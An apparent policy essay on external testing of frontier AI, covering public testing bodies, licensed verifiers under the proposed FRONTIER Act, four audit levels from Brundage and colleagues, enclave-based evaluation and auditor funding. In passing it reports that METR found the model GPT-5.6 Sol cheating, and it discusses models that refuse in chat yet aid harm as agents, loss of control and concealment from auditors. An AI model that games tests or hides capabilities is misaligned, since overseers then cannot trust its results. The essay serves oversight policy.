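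The plan also suits OpenAI's interests. A federal framework would override state laws on the same risks, so OpenAI would answer to one set of rules instead of several. The federal tester could not stop a release, and because its evaluations would have a deadline, a shortage of testers would lead to missed evaluations rather than delays for OpenAI. If Congress passed the whole package but kept CAISI's funding at $20 million, labs could no longer be subject to the state rules, and CAISI could be too small to examine all their models. A proposed ban on federal use of unevaluated models could also favour companies that get a place in the testing queue.

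The deadline is not strong evidence of bad faith, because a much tougher bill also has one (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). OpenAI's lobbying record on a bill that funded CAISI but left state laws alone would be better evidence. Anthropic has also backed outside testing. Its policy framework says that self-assessment "is not enough" and supports pooled funding for qualified evaluators, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Legislators can accept both companies' support and still change the terms, for example by suspending the deadline whenever CAISI's funding falls below an agreed level.

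### Pay and speed

Critics doubt that governments can pay enough to attract good testers. According to the Federation's laboratory proposal, even new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the cap on most government salaries. H.R. 9363 would relax that cap for only 15 people. If CAISI paid each employee a million dollars, as a frontier lab might, even a $100 million budget would cover only 100 people and leave nothing for computers.

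AISI's success in hiring is good evidence that some experts will work for a public tester at much lower pay than the labs offer, in exchange for influence and early access. CAISI also employs Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models. AISI's success is weaker evidence that a body several times larger could hire enough such people.

Other bills would give the government more AI specialists to draw on. The science committee also approved the CREATE AI Act, which would write the National AI Research Resource into law and give more academics computing power and data. That access could help people learn to test large models without first working at an AI lab. The BRIDGE AI Act, described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, would bring specialists from universities, national laboratories and companies into the cybersecurity agency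 CISA.

Slow hiring and construction are a bigger problem than low pay. Recent federal research centres took about 18 months to set up. At the rate AISI estimated in February, models would be able to complete hacking tasks about 14 times longer by the end of that period. Expanding CAISI's team would probably help sooner than founding a new centre. OpenAI suggests that evaluators use AI to keep up. METR has shown that this can work, though with mistakes. However, it would make public testers more dependent on the companies whose models they use.

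### Testing without authority

Skilled testers may change little if officials don't have to listen to them, as seems to have happened to CAISI when the government blocked Fable. Expanding CAISI without giving it more powers might improve its reports without giving them more influence over decisions.

AISI has no legal power over labs, but companies have fixed flaws it reported. Labs usually want to fix a weakness that would embarrass them, so good testing can be enough to get it fixed. Testing is much less effective when a finding would delay a profitable release, or when the evidence is in records that a lab would rather keep private.

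The American AI Security Act would supply the missing authority. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA their most powerful models before release, and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review them, with a possible 30 more, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment. They could go ahead if the government missed the deadline, according to MeriTalk.

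This bill would let the NSA demand models, while H.R. 9363 would fund CAISI. If Congress passed both without connecting them, the NSA could obtain a model, but many of the people best able to test it would work at CAISI. The EU already has a version of this problem, since it has strong powers but few testers. The record supports the critics on this point, but it also shows that authority without skilled staff is not much better.

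### Political control over results

The government can also stop its own testers from publishing, as it did in June with most of CAISI's assessments. Publication was not assured even before then. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

Supporters of H.R. 9363 reply that a statute would protect CAISI from a hostile administration. It would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit. But the bill leaves publication to the director, who works for the commerce secretary, so it would not have prevented the halt in June. Annual reports to Congress would help a little, since they must cover AI capabilities that affect national security, but they need not include results for individual models.

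A more direct safeguard would be a duty to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed time, leaving out details that could help an attacker. OpenAI's blueprint comes closest, because it would require developers to disclose CAISI's findings. The White House could then no longer keep a result secret simply by telling CAISI not to publish it. But the lab would write the public account, and if officials still forbade CAISI to speak, nobody outside government could check it.

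## Proposals for independent auditors and legal rights to information

Auditors outside government could still publish if the White House told CAISI to stay silent, which is one reason not to leave all the testing to governments. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, gives several more. Most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and are slow to adapt when models change, and a thorough audit needs extended access to a company's private records. Brundage and colleagues also don't want a single institution to hold most of the power over AI oversight. They propose that private auditors do the work while governments set standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones.

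The halt to CAISI's publications supports the argument about power, although AISI's success in finding flaws weakens the one about skill. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that test AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, which might get more work if governments adopted the paper's proposals.

### What auditors would examine

Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, behaviour the developer didn't intend, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harm to users such as emotional dependence. For each, they would check whether the company's claims are true and whether it follows its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

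Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can still give a false impression of the risks. A lab might show auditors its safest model while running a more dangerous one internally, or it might loosen a filter or connect a new tool a week after the audit. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may still help cause harm when it works through a long task as an agent. Safeguards on a product also offer little protection if someone can steal the model from a poorly secured training cluster.

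Auditors would also study a lab's computing hardware and how the lab makes decisions. Hardware records are useful because even a secret training run needs processors. If auditors can account for nearly all of a lab's computing power, the lab has little left to train a large undisclosed model.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit because audits vary in how much confidence they justify. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026.

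| Level | Length | Main access | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off; raw reasoning; some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and testing logs, computing records, past incidents, staff interviews | $1m or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Years | All model weights and training data; any system, decision or relevant employee | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
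| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At level 1, auditors mostly rely on the company's statements about what they can't test. They can find dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, but would probably miss deliberate concealment and abilities that need skilled elicitation. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

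At level 2, auditors collect most of the evidence themselves. They rerun some of the lab's tests, compare its written policies with what staff do, and check that the model they tested is the one customers get. This should expose carelessness and hand-picked results, but the auditors still assume that the lab isn't deceiving them and that the parts they sampled are typical.

Level 3 gives auditors the authority to examine anything over several years, including major decisions as the company makes them. They would probably detect most concealment and any large undisclosed training run if their monitoring tools worked.

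Level 4 assumes that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Several independent teams would make unannounced visits, take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to staff who reveal hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this much certainty to check compliance with a safety agreement between the United States and China.

They recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 soon for the leading ones. METR had close to level 2 access during its eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, but it was studying the pace of AI research, not auditing the whole company.

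The rules on independence become stricter at each level. Level 1 requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest. At level 2 they must also have more than one source of income, publish the terms of their work and observe waiting periods between jobs at labs and jobs as auditors. From level 3 the lab may not pay them. Labs could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. If a lab refused access without a good reason, the auditors would assume the worst about whatever they could not examine. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation from audit firms that did poor work.

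### Licensed verifiers in Congress

Two proposals in the U.S. House would write some of this into law. The first, the Great American AI Act, is a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June (*Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). It would have CAISI license "independent verification organizations" and require any frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire one for an audit every six months.

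In July the sponsors introduced a revised version of these rules in the U.S. House of Representatives as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would license the verifiers. Only companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would need a verifier. They would have to give it unredacted records and let it assess their internal use of models as well as their public products. A lower tier of companies, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would need a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

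In both versions the lab hires its own verifier and presumably pays it. The FRONTIER Act forbids lower-tier companies from tying an auditor's pay to the result, and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. It leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers to the Commerce Department.

The verifier would send its report to Commerce and the lab at the same time, so the lab couldn't soften it first. The lab would have 14 days to say what it will do about any recommended fixes, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab would have to publish a redacted copy, and officials could challenge excessive redactions. These terms would be much better than those METR accepted at OpenAI.

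Under the federal bill, a lab could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation if it refused to hire a verifier, withheld records, ignored these deadlines or failed to follow its own safety framework. The state laws cap total liability for an incident at $1 million to $3 million, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A lab would not automatically be fined for rejecting a verifier's recommended fix if it replied on time, even if the verifier called the reply inadequate. Commerce would have to write rules on when a fix becomes compulsory.

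If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, but would have to give the company at least a preliminary reason. In the Fable case, by contrast, Commerce published neither its directive nor its reasons.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but wants officials to have more options between a recommendation and an emergency order, so that they can make companies fix problems early. Its criticism seems right, since most faults an auditor finds will be serious but won't threaten an imminent catastrophe.

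The bill also makes it safer for verifiers to report problems. Under the June draft, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would let the verifier keep its licence if it could show that it had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate fix that the lab failed to make.

Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois already have frontier laws, but only the Illinois law requires outside audits. It also notes that Virginia has told officials to study licensed verifiers. Trahan's office expects the federal rules to replace all three state frontier laws.

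### Rights to reports, data and testing

Compulsory reporting would help governments learn facts that a lab already knows. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while the FRONTIER Act gives them 72 hours. The Act's definition of an incident includes "loss of control" of a model without requiring an injury, so the Medicare breach would be more likely to qualify than under California's law. Large developers would also report on the risks of their internal models every three months. But these reports would be confidential, and the Australian government would still have relied on American officials to pass on a warning.

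Academics could also have a legal right to data from AI labs. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives them one for the largest online platforms. A national authority checks that the researchers are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data safe. The platform must then supply data for research on risks to the public. It can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it has to propose another way to provide what the researchers need. A similar law for AI labs could, for instance, let researchers use anonymised chat records to measure how often chatbots give dangerous medical advice. This approach would suit slow, careful studies better than tests before a release. Private conversations are also hard to anonymise.

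People who test public AI products need protection more than they need data. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that companies' terms of service discourage this work because researchers fear losing their accounts or being sued. They asked labs to promise not to punish good-faith testers who follow rules on disclosing flaws. A law could make that promise binding, but it would need to distinguish testers from attackers, who may send the same prompts. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only those who follow established good practice.

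The House proposals give licensed verifiers much more protection. If a model that a verifier had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and a verifier that had followed the rules would not be liable. Without some protection, few firms would risk auditing a product that could cause billions of dollars of damage. But this immunity also covers carelessness, so verifiers' main reason to be thorough would be the threat of losing their licence.

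Whistleblower law can bring out facts that reporting forms don't cover. The June draft would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their managers. It also refers to a law for federal employees that covers serious dangers to public safety, so it may protect warnings about conduct that is dangerous but legal. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. But the draft doesn't list outside evaluators among those to whom staff can safely report. It therefore might not have helped the researchers OpenAI dismissed, whose dispute was partly about communication with METR. Congress could fix this by adding licensed verifiers to the list.

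### Testing without seeing the secrets

Labs would have less reason to refuse outside testers if a test revealed nothing about the model except the result. One method uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. The lab loads an encrypted model and the tester loads encrypted questions. The chip then issues a signed record of the program it is running, so both sides can confirm that it is the agreed program. The model answers inside the enclave, and only the agreed output, such as a score, leaves it. The lab never sees the questions, so it can't train later models on them.

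The non-profit OpenMined makes software for secure evaluation of AI systems. It has tried the software with Anthropic and AISI on Nvidia H100 chips, but Brundage and colleagues note that these trials used only small systems that weren't in commercial use. CAISI also began working with OpenMined on such evaluation in 2026.

The secrecy limits what testers can learn. METR examined what GPT-5.6 Sol had done and found that it was cheating, which a tester who received only a score could have missed. The two sides could agree to release transcripts, but these might contain the information the lab wanted to hide. The chip's signed record proves which program ran, but it doesn't prove that the lab supplied the same model its customers use. A sealed test also provides no information about training or past incidents. The method is best for sensitive questions with clear answers, such as classified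 tests of weapons knowledge, where neither the government nor the lab wants to show the other everything.

### Who should pay the evaluators

The simplest arrangement is for each lab to pay its own evaluator, as companies pay the auditors of their accounts. Funding grows with the amount of evaluation work, and taxpayers contribute nothing, but the evaluator has a reason to please the lab.

Credit ratings show how being paid by the company under review can affect an auditor's judgement. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors for corporate ratings until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until it also began charging issuers, after which the difference disappeared. This is strong evidence because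 the bonds were the same and only the source of payment changed. Decades later, agencies paid by issuers gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that soon collapsed. In 2010, Congress asked regulators to study a system that would assign an agency to each security, but the regulators never adopted one.

Company audits went wrong in a similar way. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, and approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, required independent directors to choose the auditor, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. Inspection seems to have helped. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that foreign auditors the board could inspect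 were more likely to warn that a client might fail than those whose governments blocked inspection. But conflicts of interest persist, and in 2020 the German company Wirecard collapsed after auditors had approved its accounts for years.

The best evidence for independent auditing comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions. The experiment made all these changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Repeating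 a smoke measurement is also easier than repeating an AI auditor's judgement about a future catastrophe.

A levy on all labs could reproduce this arrangement, and no lab could threaten to take its money elsewhere. A small levy would be enough. If the five labs that have agreements with CAISI each had two level 2 audits a year at $1 million per audit, the total would be $10 million, the same as CAISI's annual appropriation. Assigning auditors at random from a list of qualified firms would make it harder for political appointees to favour lenient or friendly ones.

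Government grants would also separate evaluators from labs, but a hostile administration could cut the funding. Philanthropy is faster than government and can pay for unpopular work. Its conflict-of-interest rules would have to cover donors who own shares in labs as well as the labs, and strict rules would exclude much of the money that may soon be available. A reasonable mixture would use a levy to fund routine audits and grants from governments and foundations to fund research into better tests.

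### Security, cost and the shortage of auditors

Labs can fairly object that giving more auditors access to a model's weights increases the risk of leaks or theft. Brundage and colleagues suggest on-site work, monitored computers, and dividing an audit so that no outsider sees everything. The FRONTIER Act lets labs set security rules for licensed verifiers but requires the verifier's report to describe any serious limits on access, so readers can see whether a lab has used security as an excuse to withhold information. In the lower tier, labs could restrict note-taking, which would make it hard for an auditor to defend a disputed finding.

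The cost would be small for the companies the bill covers. A company that only just qualified for the lower tier would have about $17 million in annual revenue but spend about $333 million on AI. A $600,000 audit would equal 3.6 per cent of its revenue but less than 0.2 per cent of its AI spending. The staff time and disclosure an audit requires are stronger grounds for objection. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry has criticised the June draft's auditing and data-sharing rules.

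Audits can also become a formality, because an auditor can truthfully report that a company has followed a vague safety framework. The bill's top tier avoids this by requiring the verifier to assess whether the framework is good enough, but that standard is also vague. The verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, for example by comparing new medicines with a small chance of a pandemic. Honest experts could disagree completely, and a verifier that wanted to keep its client could easily justify the answer the client preferred. Specific tests that the auditor chooses, with a second team repeating some of them, would leave less room for disagreement and bias.

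There may not be enough auditors at first. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece in the newsletter Amuse on X, warns that if only a few firms qualify, waiting for an assessment could hold companies back almost as effectively as a ban. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by giving companies at least a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first verifier with room for clients, and by requiring a yearly study of the market. In the June draft, the period began when the law passed, whether or not any verifier existed.

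The shortage of qualified auditors makes independence harder to protect. Many people who can audit a frontier lab have worked at one, so making former staff wait a long time before auditing would exclude some of the best candidates. A short waiting period, full disclosure of shares and teams that mix former lab staff with other auditors would probably do more good than a complete ban on former staff, at least until universities and public institutes have trained more people.

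### What each remedy would fix

The table lists the main proposals for public and independent testing and shows whether each would make outsiders less dependent on labs for private information, expertise or permission to test.

| Remedy | Private facts | Skill | Permission | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger public testing bodies | No | Yes | No | Officials can keep the results secret |
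| Compulsory government testing | Partly | No | Yes | Needs skilled testers to be useful |
| Licensed verifiers | Yes | Yes, through private firms | Yes, for the verifier | The lab hires the verifier and may reject its advice |
| Compulsory incident reports | Yes, if the lab noticed the incident | No | No | Reports may stay confidential |
| Data access for vetted researchers | Partly | Partly, over time | Yes, for approved projects | Too slow for tests before release |
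| Protection for good-faith testers | No | Partly, through practice | Yes, for public products | Doesn't reach internal models |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, if staff know and speak up | No | No | May not cover talking to evaluators |
| Privacy-preserving tests | Partly (test results) | No | Partly, by making labs more willing | Proven only on small systems |
| A levy with randomly assigned auditors | No | Yes | No | Someone has to decide who qualifies |
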